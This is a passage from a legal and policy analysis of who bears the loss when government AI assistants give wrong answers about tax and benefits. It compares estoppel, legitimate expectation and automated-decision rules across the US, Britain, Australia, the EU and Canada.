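People misled by an American agency often argue estoppel, a rule that stops one party from going back on a statement that another has reasonably relied on. The modern cases start with the US Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947). Farmers in Idaho told a local committee acting for the government's crop insurer that they were planting 460 acres of spring wheat, 400 of them on land already sown with winter wheat. The committee said they could insure the whole crop, but a regulation excluded the reseeded land. When drought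 destroyed most of the wheat, the insurer refused to pay.

The US Supreme Court accepted that the farmers had reasonably believed the committee, and assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay. It still ruled against them by five votes to four. The majority held that publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, had given everyone legal notice of the regulation, and that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its agent is exceeding his authority. Justice Jackson dissented, arguing that a farmer who tried to read the whole Register would have no time to plant crops.

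In Heckler v. Community Health Services (1984), a home-care provider had asked a government contractor whether Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, would reimburse salaries that a federal grant already covered. The contractor wrongly said that it would. The Supreme Court let the government take the money back, partly because the provider was losing only money it should never have had. The Court also thought the provider should not have relied on oral advice, because an official who has to write advice down will think about it and others can review it. A chatbot's answer is in writing, but no official has thought about it or reviewed it before the user reads it.

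In *Heckler*, the US Supreme Court declined to say that estoppel could never work against the government. Lower courts took this as encouragement, but the Court noted in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed.

Charles Richmond was a former Navy welder who received a disability pension and drove a school bus. He could keep the pension as long as he didn't earn too much, and in 1986 he asked a Navy personnel office how much overtime he could work. A specialist there explained a rule that Congress had repealed four years earlier and gave him an out-of-date form that repeated it. Richmond worked the overtime and lost six months of pension, worth $3,993. An AI assistant that retrieves an old web page could easily mislead someone in the same way.

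The Court ruled against Richmond on constitutional grounds. Under the Appropriations Clause, money can leave the Treasury only if a statute authorises it, and the statute in this case denied him payment for those six months. If an official's mistake could create a right to payment, officials could spend money that Congress had refused to provide.

Suing for negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did, wouldn't have helped either. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for many wrongs its employees commit, but not for misrepresentation.

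The board that first heard Richmond's appeal noted that the mistake came from the Navy, while another agency ran the pension scheme. One assistant can now answer for many agencies, so if America.gov's chatbot misinformed someone about passports, the State Department could likewise object that the mistake was not its own.

### Legitimate expectation in Britain

British courts give misled people a somewhat better chance. Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, a public body may have to keep a clear promise if breaking it would be unfair. The person must also have disclosed all the relevant facts, since an assurance given without them means little.

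HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, explains in its internal manual how it applies this. In HMRC's *ADML1200*, the starting point is that wrong advice doesn't bind the authority. According to HMRC's *ADML1300*, it does so only if all of the following are true:

- The taxpayer made plain that she wanted fully considered advice, and what she would use it for.
- She supplied all the relevant information.
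- The advice was clear and came without qualifications.
- She acted, or failed to act, because of it.
- She would suffer real harm if HMRC now applied the law correctly.
- Doing so would be so unfair that it amounted to an abuse of power.

An answer from GOV.UK Chat would probably fail several of these tests. GDS, not HMRC, runs the assistant, and a user can't ask it for fully considered advice. Users also agree under DSIT's terms not to enter personal data, so a user who complies may be unable to supply all the relevant facts. Each answer comes with a reminder to check it, so HMRC could argue that none is unqualified.

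HMRC's public statement is looser than the manual. As the accountants' professional body ICAEW summarises it in *When can you rely on HMRC guidance?* (2023), HMRC may be bound if it was reasonable for the taxpayer to expect this and a change of position would be seriously detrimental. ICAEW suggests keeping printouts of webchats as evidence.

Published guidance can create a legitimate expectation too. Tax Adviser's *Critical importance* describes the Vacation Rentals case, in which the Upper Tribunal held that a company could expect HMRC to apply its own published guidance on value added tax and card payments. If GOV.UK Chat repeats a page that is wrong, the user may therefore do better to base a claim on the page than on the chat. A taxpayer who succeeds is protected only for the past. Under HMRC's *ADML2000*, staff must tell her the correct rule in writing, and she normally has to follow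 it from the date she learned of the error.

The most encouraging case for misled citizens is a benefits case, described in *Note on R (K) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2023) by Public Law Project, the charity that represented the claimant. K, a single mother of two disabled sons, received extra Universal Credit for the younger one while he was doing an apprenticeship. She had told the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) about the apprenticeship and repeatedly asked whether the payments were right, and officials assured her that they were. About 18 months later, the department decided that she had not been entitled to the money and demanded £8,623.20. Repayment would have taken about 14 years at £50 a month, roughly the deduction she faced at first.

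The DWP apologised but refused three times to waive the debt. The High Court held that all three refusals were unlawful and that recovery would breach K's legitimate expectation. Williams's *Overpayments and ‘legitimate expectation’* reports that the judge took into account that K had spent the money believing it was hers. She had also lost the chance to have her son switch to a course that would have kept the payments lawful.

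The government had argued that an official's mistake can't override the benefit regulations. Mrs Justice Steyn answered that K wasn't asking for further payments to which she had no right. The law allowed the department to recover overpayments but didn't require it to, so it could obey the regulations and still let her keep the money. K won where Richmond lost because she wanted to keep money the state had already paid, while he wanted the state to pay him.

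Few people will benefit from the ruling. The judge expected few claimants to meet the test, and Public Law Project reports that the DWP recorded 337,000 Universal Credit overpayments caused by official error in 2020/21 and waived about ten. *High Court Allows Judicial Review Claim on Universal Credit Overpayment Recovery* (2023), published by GCN Chambers, where one of K's barristers practises, gives 370,000 cases, worth £228 million.

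K's argument is also difficult to use, because a claimant has to make it through judicial review in a higher court, which usually requires a lawyer. In the Upper Tribunal's *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v IL (ESA)* (2025), Judge Butler confirmed that an ordinary benefits tribunal can correct the size of such an overpayment but can't stop its recovery on the ground that the department caused it.

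GOV.UK Chat has no access to users' files, unlike the officials who dealt with K. If a department gave its assistant access to benefit records and the assistant told a signed-in claimant that her payments were correct, she could argue, much as K did, that the department already knew every relevant fact and had given her a clear answer about her own case. A general warning at the foot of the screen would be a weaker defence there than it is for an answer about the rules. Departments should expect their legal exposure to grow as they move from general to personal information, even if they never change the terms.

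### Three kinds of loss

Someone who relies on a wrong answer can end up owing tax or having to repay a benefit, with penalties and interest, or can miss out on something they were entitled to. The law treats these outcomes very differently.

Suppose a woman in Britain is raising her orphaned grandson and owns a second flat. She asks GOV.UK Chat whether she will owe tax if she gives the flat to her sister, and it wrongly says no, as it did when the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group asked a similar question about a house. It also wrongly tells her she can't get Guardian's Allowance. She gives the flat away and doesn't claim the allowance. A year after the tax was due, she discovers both mistakes.

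On a taxable gain of £40,000 at 24%, she owes £9,600. This example assumes interest at 7.5% and HMRC penalties of £1,000. The allowance is worth about £23 a week, or £1,196 over the year. A late claim covers only the previous three months, so it recovers £299.

| Loss | Amount | In Britain | A comparable case in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | £9,600 | She pays, unless HMRC's wrong advice binds it | The taxpayer pays; estoppel almost never works |
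| Interest | £720 | She pays | The taxpayer pays, unless a statute allows a waiver |
| Penalties | £1,000 | She may escape them with a reasonable excuse | The taxpayer may escape them by showing reasonable cause and good faith |
| Missed allowance | £897 | She loses it | The taxpayer gets no extra time to claim a missed relief |

The wrong answer cost her £9,600 only if she would have kept the flat had she been given a correct one. If she would have given it to her sister anyway, she would have owed the tax regardless. *Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025) discusses an American equivalent, in which the IRS tool leads an employee to believe that the cost of a business degree is deductible. The IRS won't allow the deduction, even if the employee would never have enrolled without it.

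Charging interest is less unfair than it looks, because she had the use of the money for a year. In a savings account at 4%, £9,600 would have earned her £384, a little over half of what HMRC charges. But people who have already spent the money get no such benefit, and waivers are rare. In the US, a federal employee named Schlossnagle relied on wrong official advice about paying for pension credit. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, cited Richmond and concluded that he had to pay the interest for 1985 to 1991 as well as the additional principal.

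Someone who relied on a wrong answer has the best chance of relief from penalties, because a penalty is meant to punish a failure to take care, and they asked first. *Traps for the unwary* (Williamson, 2018) describes the case of Mark Beardwood, who let his house while living abroad. He read on GOV.UK that he didn't have to file a tax return for a year in which his income was below his allowances. HMRC fined him £1,600 for not filing, although another of its teams had waived his wife's penalties on the same facts. The tribunal cancelled the fine and called his conduct "exemplary". When it asked what more he could have done, HMRC replied that he should have phoned its helpline. DSIT now says its assistant makes such calls unnecessary.

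Which? is more pessimistic about GOV.UK Chat. It thinks an AI error is unlikely to get a penalty overturned, because the app keeps telling people to check its answers and gives them links for doing so. That may be right for someone who never opened a link, but someone who opened one and found the page as confusing as the tribunal found the one Beardwood read would have a good case. Users also have to prove what they were told. *Are we mad?*, a blog post by the accountancy firm BKL, describes a taxpayer named Kirkman who lost his penalty appeal after failing to give the date of the HMRC call he relied on.

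American law is similar, though a taxpayer's own expertise can count against him. Cauble cites a lawyer who blamed a tax form's instructions but failed to persuade the Tax Court that he had reasonable cause. The automatic relief for written advice covers advice from an officer or employee of the IRS, so it is unlikely to help a chatbot's users even if the chatbot carries no disclaimer.

The missed allowance is the smallest sum here, but the law protects her least against losing it. She has no penalty or demand to challenge. The doctrine of legitimate expectation doesn't help her, because it holds a public body to what it said, and she wants the opposite of what the assistant said. In another of Cauble's examples, the IRS tool may wrongly lead a student to pay tax on a swimming scholarship. If the student discovers the mistake after the deadline for amending her return, her reliance on the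 tool doesn't extend the deadline.

Such losses can result from an editorial policy as well as from a bug. Williamson complained in 2018 that GOV.UK's page on the marriage allowance, a tax break for couples, wrongly ruled out some who qualified. GDS was reluctant to correct the error, even though the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group had often pointed it out. Williamson attributed this to GDS putting wording that worked for 80% of users ahead of the other 20%.

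Bob Hamilton, the commissioner of Canada's tax authority, takes the position that the agency isn't liable when people act on wrong information from its staff. At a parliamentary hearing in October 2025 on the accuracy of the agency's call centres, the MP Gérard Deltell asked him whether the honest citizen or the agency would pay for the agency's mistakes. Hamilton replied, "It is a problem." Deltell then asked whether the agency had worked out how much Canadians had lost. Hamilton expressed sympathy with the frustration but, according to the Western Standard, gave no figure.

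### Who should bear the loss

The fullest criticism of this state of affairs comes from the American law professors Blank and Osofsky. For *Automated Agencies* (2023), they studied the automated tools that federal agencies use to explain the law and interviewed the officials responsible for them. They call the underlying problem "simplexity", which *Simplexity* (Blank and Osofsky, 2025) defines as a government explaining the law in clear and simple terms without mentioning its complexity or simplifying the law itself. The exceptions left out of a short answer still apply to the citizen who receives it.

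They argue that this is unfair as well as confusing. People with good lawyers get the full law, while everyone else has to act on the summary. An over-generous answer does no harm until someone audits the return, so its consequences are also uneven. Cauble cites an estimate that Black taxpayers in the United States face audit rates 2.9 to 4.7 times those of other taxpayers. Paying for help doesn't fully protect people either. When Cauble asked 143 professional tax preparers where they would look for the answer to a client's question, 85 mentioned the IRS's informal guidance or its website.

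Blank and Osofsky propose several remedies. Two would shift some of the risk to the government:

- Agencies should let people hold them to "unilateral" guidance, meaning statements that are the same for every user.
- People should be able to use any reasonable reliance on an automated tool as a defence against penalties, including reliance on "bilateral" guidance, which depends on what the user enters.

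They wouldn't make bilateral guidance binding, because its quality depends on the user's answers and people could abuse it. A taxpayer might not mention that a piece of equipment has nothing to do with his business, and then claim the deduction the tool approved.

Their other proposals would make the risk easier to see. Agencies would warn users where the law is unsettled, state in plain words whether an answer is binding, date their answers, keep a public archive of changes, and let people download the whole exchange.

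Cauble doubts that the line between unilateral and bilateral guidance is in the right place. The IRS tool offers fixed answers to fixed questions, so the agency can foresee every path through it. It works like a printed flowchart shown one branch at a time, but its answers seem personalized, which arguably makes relying on them more reasonable. With generative AI, the agency can't predict the answers. On Cauble's reasoning, the case for making answers binding is therefore much weaker for an assistant like GOV.UK Chat than for the older tools. But the department, not its users, chose to create that risk by using software whose answers it can't predict.

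The Supreme Court gave the main argument against such proposals in Richmond, long before anyone made them about chatbots. It reasoned that binding the government to its mistakes would override the statutes those mistakes contradict. Doing so would also invite endless litigation, and agencies might protect themselves by telling the public less.

The point about statutes is strong. If a wrong answer lowered one taxpayer's bill, she would pay less than a neighbour with the same income who had received a correct answer. By GDS's own figure, about one answer in ten is inaccurate, so binding the state to every answer would replace Parliament's rules with a model's mistakes many times a day. But this is an argument about who may decide to compensate people, and the Court itself noted that Congress can pass a law to help people misled by officials.

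The prediction that agencies would say less is plausible but harder to judge. GOV.UK Chat already refuses some questions, even though its terms exclude almost all liability. It repeatedly declined to tell a Which? writer how to reduce inheritance tax. Silence also hurts people who can't afford an adviser, so a rule that made departments much more cautious could harm those it was meant to protect.

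Of the three kinds of loss, these objections are strongest for the tax itself, which should normally remain due. They hardly apply to penalties, because tax law in both countries already excuses people who behaved reasonably, and waiving their penalties doesn't give up money that the legislature meant to collect from careful people. Governments could adopt Blank and Osofsky's penalty defence for users of official assistants without much difficulty, as long as it covered only those who entered the facts honestly.

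Restoring missed entitlements would need a modest change in the law. Parliament could extend the time limit for anyone who can show that an official assistant wrongly told them they didn't qualify. The grandmother would then get her £897, which the state would have paid anyway if the answer had been right.

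## Whether an act by the assistant counts as a government decision

The grandmother who missed out on Guardian's Allowance didn't claim it because an assistant had told her she didn't qualify. The tax authority therefore had no claim to consider. If it had refused her in writing, she could have asked for reasons and appealed. People usually get those rights when they receive a decision, so it matters whether an assistant's act counts as one.

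A decision also starts the time limit for a challenge. In Australia, the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977 normally gives people 28 days from receiving a federal decision to take it to court, and lets them ask for written reasons. Canada's Federal Court allows 30 days. In England and Wales, a claim for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, must start promptly and within three months. Someone whose complaint isn't about a decision may have no deadline, but may also have nowhere to take it.

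Treating an act as a government decision can work against people too, because a decision that nobody challenges in time usually stands even if it is wrong. But it also restricts the public body, which often can't reverse a final decision.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the grandmother had a more capable assistant that could issue documents and submit claims. She asks it for a certificate showing that her grandson lives with her, and it issues one with her old address. The certificate only repeats what a register contains, so it is hard to identify a decision that anyone made. But a school may turn the boy away because of the old address.

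She then starts a claim for the allowance, and the assistant rejects her form as incomplete because she hasn't uploaded a death certificate for the boy's father. The assistant has applied a rule about eligibility and got it wrong, although a missing document looks like a clerical matter. In Britain, a guardian can sometimes get the allowance when only one parent has died, for example if nobody knows where the other one is.

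If the assistant wrongly tells someone that they can't claim, they may never apply, even though the assistant hasn't refused them anything.

Lastly, the assistant might submit the claim and the tax authority's computer might send it back. The computer may have assessed the claim and refused it, or it may have failed to match her date of birth to a record and never assessed the claim. She can appeal against a refusal, but after a failed match she has to correct the problem and send the claim again, perhaps losing some weeks of money. If the assistant reports both as "your claim was unsuccessful", she can't tell whether to appeal or resubmit.

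### Australia

The leading Australian case is about a letter that an official produced with a computer template and didn't read. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. In December 2014 Pintarich received a letter in a Deputy Commissioner's name, agreeing to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43 by 30 January. The letter said this "payout figure" included interest. He showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later decided to cancel only part of the interest and wanted him to pay the rest.

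The official responsible, Ian Celantano, had typed details into the template, and the system had generated the letter and sent it from another place. He hadn't expected the letter to mention interest. He also thought he needed a senior officer's approval to cancel more than A$75,000 of the interest, although he had the legal power to cancel all of it.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges of the Federal Court of Australia read the letter as Pintarich had, as an offer to settle the whole debt, but he lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Celantano had made up his mind about the payment date but not about the interest. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such a mix-up was unlikely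 to happen often. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) traces their test to an earlier refugee case, in which the judges had to work out when a tribunal's decision became final and nobody doubted that a human had reached a conclusion.

Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought the test was out of date because the way officials usually make decisions might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past" as agencies automate. He would have asked whether the act fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. He reasoned that if Celantano had dictated a letter and signed a mistyped version without reading it, the office could not have disowned it, and he saw no reason to treat a template letter differently. He also worried about others like Pintarich's bank, which had lent money relying on the letter.

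Kerr's argument is stronger, at least for automated systems. The only evidence that no mental process had taken place came from inside the tax office, and a citizen can't see that evidence when a letter arrives. The office argued that no decision existed, but it had a less drastic way to deal with the mistake. As Kerr pointed out, it could have argued that it had made a decision but that the error made it invalid. A court would then have examined the error.

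If a court applied the majority's test strictly, an assistant could never decide anything by itself, and there might be no person like Celantano whose thoughts the court could examine. The ruling probably doesn't go that far, because it concerned a power that the Commissioner could use only after being satisfied of certain things, and the majority accepted that their description might not fit every issue. The 1977 review statute also expressly counts giving or refusing a certificate as making a decision, which helps with the grandmother's first problem. Parliament can also let software decide, as it did for business names in section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which Kerr cited. An Australian agency should look for a similar clause in its own legislation before it lets an assistant grant or refuse anything.

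Even Kerr's test has limits. He gave the example of a dog catcher who issues a tax demand, which people can ignore because a dog catcher has no power to tax. If a central digital unit runs the assistant and another department runs the benefit, a refusal by the assistant may likewise have no legal force, but the grandmother is unlikely to ignore it.

The royal commission on Robodebt, the automated debt scheme, recommended in 2023 that Australia create a legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on one between November 2024 and January 2025, but no general statute appears to have followed. A narrower amendment to the Privacy Act 1988 takes effect on 10 December 2026. It will require federal agencies and many companies to describe in their privacy policies how they use computer programs in decisions that could significantly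 affect people. This will help people find out about automation, but it won't make an assistant's act a decision they can appeal.

### The European Union

EU law mostly lets member states define an administrative decision. Since 2017, for example, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a fully automatic system to issue an administrative act if legislation permits it and the matter involves no discretion or judgement. A German court therefore does not need to look for a mental process behind such an act.

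The common rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Governments can still automate such decisions where EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. The regulation also makes exceptions for contracts and explicit consent, but in those cases people have the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

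The EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in *SCHUFA*, a ruling of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked the agency how it had scored her, and it withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and under a narrower reading SCHUFA, which could explain it, would have had no duty to do so as a decision-maker.

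This reasoning fits the case where another system refuses the claim. Suppose the assistant labels the grandmother "not a guardian", and the tax authority's computer refuses every claim with that label. Under *SCHUFA*, the label may itself count as the decision, even though the authority sends the refusal. The ruling is less helpful if the assistant steers her away from applying, because then only she has relied on its answer. The gap in her protection is much the same in both cases, but a court would have to go beyond *SCHUFA* to close it in the second.

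In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court added that people subject to such decisions can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company can't meet this demand just by providing a formula. Article 22 remains in force. The European Commission proposed rewording it in November 2025, but Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) noted in May 2026 that the EU, unlike Britain, had not loosened its limits on automated hiring decisions.

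The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An assistant that only explains benefit rules probably falls outside this category, but one that tells a signed-in claimant she isn't entitled may well fall inside it. The Act exempts narrow procedural tasks that pose no significant risk, which might include checking a form for gaps. The exemption never covers systems that profile people.

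Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an authority bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even when an official made the final decision, but there must still be a decision.

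Few people are likely to get an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit eligibility, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the same high-risk category.

### Britain

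Under section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, a computer can make a benefit decision or issue a certificate, as long as an officer is responsible for the computer's operation. The lack of a mental process therefore wouldn't stop a claimant from appealing against a computer's refusal.

Data protection law gives people further rights. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that these took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. The old rule prohibited significant automated decisions, with a few exceptions. The new rules allow most of them and give people what the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, calls "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults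 on draft automated decision making guidance*).

The public body must tell the person about the decision, let her make representations, provide human intervention if she asks, and let her contest the result. Under the ICO's draft guidance, as Gray and Lethaby (2026) summarise it, the body must explain how to use these rights when it gives her the decision. For an assistant, that means putting the information in the chat and not just in a privacy notice.

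Tighter limits still apply to sensitive information such as health records. An automated decision on a disability benefit, for example, would need the claimant's explicit consent or a legal basis with a substantial public interest.

These rules apply only to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) defines a decision as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. The decision must involve evaluating personal information. A card reader that rejects a type of payment card isn't making a decision, because a human at the business has already decided which cards to accept.

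Software that returns a form because the postcode is missing is much like that card reader. If a language model reads the grandmother's account of the father's disappearance and finds it inadequate, it is evaluating her circumstances. That distinction is sensible, but a department could use it to refuse human review. Suppose a programmer has written a fixed rule that every claim needs two death certificates. The department could argue that a human made this decision in advance, so the grandmother has no right under Article 22C to have a human review it. The rule would be just as wrong, and it would affect every guardian in her position.

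The ICO gives granting or refusing a benefit as one example of a legal effect. The effect doesn't have to be bad for the person, except under the separate provisions for law enforcement (*Automated individual decision-making*, 2018). So the general rules can apply when an assistant issues a document as well as when it refuses one. They probably still don't cover a residency certificate copied straight from a register, because copying involves no evaluation.

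The grandmother's tap on "confirm" is unlikely to count as meaningful human involvement. According to the ICO, the person involved must have enough training to understand the system, be able to change the outcome, and step in before the decision takes effect. Someone who only enters data doesn't qualify. Occasional spot checks by staff aren't enough, because most decisions would go unchecked. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision may also look for human involvement at the wrong point. For instance, a department might find an official who signs every refusal and overlook the software that had already decided which claims reached that official.

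Steering is the hardest case under the draft guidance. An answer that uses no personal information isn't an automated decision about anyone, even if it discourages many people. The argument for treating an answer as a decision is much stronger when the assistant looks at a claimant's record and tells her she doesn't qualify. The ICO lists effects on people's choices and on their access to public services among the signs that a decision is significant. It also advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone if they can't reliably tell who will be seriously affected.

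In October 2026 the ICO asked for evidence on AI agents. Its definition, quoted in the National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026), covers systems that are built on language models and have tools, memory and some autonomy in completing a task. An assistant that issues certificates could easily fit this description. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO expects organisations to assess the whole workflow, because a series of small automated choices can together have a significant effect. Having a human approve one step may therefore not be enough.

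This approach suits a claim that passes through an assistant and then a tax computer, and it leads to much the same conclusion as *SCHUFA*. *When AI Acts* (Chan, 2026) notes that the ICO expects agents to increase the number of decisions made without meaningful human involvement. People may also find those decisions difficult to challenge. The DRCF gives the example of a customer trying to contest an agent's refusal to pay a refund.

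The statutory articles are in force, but the guidance on them isn't final. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation closed on 29 May and that the ICO planned to publish a final version in the summer. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Malcolm (2026) says in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that guidance on agents should follow in spring 2027. The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which courts must take into account in relevant cases. Mondaq doesn't expect that code to take effect before 2027.

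### Canada

Canada's federal government has had a Directive on Automated Decision-Making since 2019, an internal rule for departments rather than a statute, and has amended it several times. It covers systems that make administrative decisions, meaning decisions under official powers that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It also covers systems that help officials make these decisions, for example by sorting applications or recommending a result. A department can't avoid the directive just by having an official sign at the end, so the directive is broader than the British and European rules on solely automated decisions.

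Before using such a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that produces one of four impact levels. Level I decisions have little or no effect, and any effect is brief and reversible. Effects are moderate and likely to be reversible at level II, high and difficult to reverse at level III, and very high and irreversible at level IV. Software can decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

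A residency certificate would probably be at level I, if issuing one is an administrative decision. Refusing a family its main income could be at level III. The levels are useful because they base the safeguards on the harm an error could do, not only on whether the act counts as a "decision".

The directive also requires departments to explain how and why they made a decision and to tell people about any recourse they have, but it doesn't create an appeal where the law provides none. If the grandmother dropped her claim after a wrong answer in a chat, a Canadian department might have no appeal to tell her about. Judicial review could be more flexible, though few people would go to the Federal Court over a chatbot's answer. The Federal Courts Act allows an application from anyone directly affected by a "matter", and courts have read that word more broadly than "decision".

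### The United States

American courts have focused more on what a person lost than on who or what made the decision. The Constitution forbids the government to take someone's property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court applied this to welfare payments and required a hearing before officials cut them off. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the required procedure depends on three things: how much the person stands to lose, how far extra safeguards would reduce the risk of error, and how much those safeguards would burden the government. Due process also applies to decisions made by software. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court allowed people in Michigan to pursue due process claims over a computer system that had automatically found them guilty of unemployment fraud.

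People who don't yet receive a benefit have weaker protection. The Supreme Court hasn't settled whether applicants have a property interest in a benefit, although several lower courts have held that they can. Someone who never applies has even less protection. In 1974, Ann Hansen asked a Social Security official whether she could get a survivor's benefit for mothers. He wrongly said no, and she left without applying, although the agency's manual told staff to advise people of the advantages of filing a written application. She applied about a year later and received 12 months of back payments, the maximum. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), the Supreme Court refused her the earlier payments because the law required a written application and she hadn't filed one when she first inquired.

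Congress later provided a remedy for people in Hansen's position. For some Social Security benefits, if an officer or employee of the agency misinforms someone about their eligibility and they don't apply as a result, the agency can treat them as having applied on the day they were misinformed. This directly addresses steering without treating the wrong advice as a decision. But a chatbot is neither an officer nor an employee, so its users may not benefit unless Congress or the agency extends the rule.

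Federal agencies must also follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The word "actions" may cover things that an agency wouldn't call decisions. The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including deciding who gets federal benefits.

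Agencies had until April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact systems. These include testing, human oversight and, where appropriate, timely human review and a chance to appeal. Officials can waive some of these requirements. The memorandum is an instruction to agencies, so it probably doesn't give the grandmother a right she could enforce in court. It also doesn't bind the states, which run much of the country's food assistance, Medicaid and unemployment insurance.

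### The rules applied to the four cases

No court has ruled on these exact facts, so the table gives the likely position in December 2026. It assumes that the assistant acts without an official's involvement.

| Rule | Certificate issued | Incomplete form rejected | Person steered away | Claim refused by another system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: *Pintarich* and the 1977 review Act | Probably a decision, if a statute provides for the certificate | Probably not | No | Doubtful, unless a statute lets software decide |
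| EU: GDPR Article 22 and *SCHUFA* | Unlikely to be covered | Covered if software evaluates the person | Arguable if the answer is personalised | Covered, perhaps from the assistant's step onwards |
| EU: AI Act's right to an explanation (little use before December 2027) | Unlikely | Unlikely for a simple check | Doubtful, as there may be no decision | Yes, for an essential benefit |
| Britain: Articles 22A to 22D | Unlikely if copied from a register | No for a preset rule, yes for an evaluation | Arguable if the answer is personalised | Yes |
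| Canada: the directive | Perhaps, at level I | Perhaps, as part of an assessment | Arguable, but recourse is doubtful | Yes |
| US: due process | Unlikely | Unsettled for applicants | No, though a Social Security rule may help | Yes for existing recipients, often for applicants |
| US: memorandum M-25-21 | Unlikely | Yes, if the check in effect decides access | Perhaps | Yes |

The last column applies only if the second system assessed the claim. If that system only failed to match a date of birth, there may be no decision under most of these rules, and the grandmother may still be waiting for one without knowing it.

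The rules work best for a formal refusal, where the person already knows something has gone wrong. They are much weaker for steering, which people are least likely to notice.

### Whether an assistant is only a new form of data entry

A department could reasonably argue that its assistant just helps people fill in the form. Clerks have always handed back forms with missing signatures, and leaflets have always put some people off applying. Nobody treated these as decisions, because an official made the decision later with the whole file. If every "you probably don't qualify" were a decision, the department would have to attach reasons and appeal rights to it, and tribunals might have to hear appeals about conversations in which people had left out relevant facts. The department could avoid this by making its assistant refuse to discuss eligibility, but then people who now get correct answers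 would no longer get them.

This argument holds for much of what assistants do, such as copying an address into a box or asking for a missing postcode, because these acts leave the outcome open. But it depends on people reaching the official who decides, and an assistant can prevent that. Suppose 1,000 eligible people ask about a benefit. The assistant wrongly puts off 50 of them, the other 950 apply, and officials wrongly refuse 19. Only those 19 have a decision to appeal against. The department would report that it wrongly refused 2% of eligible applicants, but 6.9% of the eligible people who asked have lost the benefit.

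The comparison with paper also has limits. A printed form is the same for everyone, so a charity can spot a bad question and get it changed for all applicants. An assistant may word its question differently in each conversation, and an outsider may never see the version that misled someone. People can also post a paper form with a blank box and a letter explaining why, which the grandmother can't do if the assistant won't submit an incomplete claim and offers no other route.

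The best solution is probably to guarantee that people can always get a decision, instead of treating every answer as a decision. Some benefit systems already come close. Under the federal rules for SNAP, the American food assistance programme, a household can establish its filing date with an incomplete application, as long as the form has a name, an address and a signature. In Britain, people who make a defective claim for Universal Credit generally get time to correct it without losing their original date.

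An assistant could follow the same principle. Whenever it tells someone that they don't qualify or that a document is missing, it could offer to submit the claim anyway, record the date, and send it to the body with the power to decide. Staff would have to handle some hopeless claims, but a clear warning about the likely result would reduce the number. If the tax authority then refused the grandmother's claim because she had only one death certificate, she could appeal against the refusal.

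## Tracing an error to the body that must answer for it

An appeal can correct a wrong decision without anyone discovering what caused it. Error attribution means finding the component that caused the error and the body responsible for it. It is needed to prevent a repeat and to settle who owes the person an explanation and who should pay.

Suppose the tenant who asked a government assistant to update his address typed "Flat 3, 41 Station Road" and approved the change, but the driving licence register now contains only "41 Station Road". A court letter sits unopened in the building's hallway, so he misses the deadline in it and has to pay £150 more. When he complains, each of several bodies could plausibly refer him to another.

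### The parties behind one transaction

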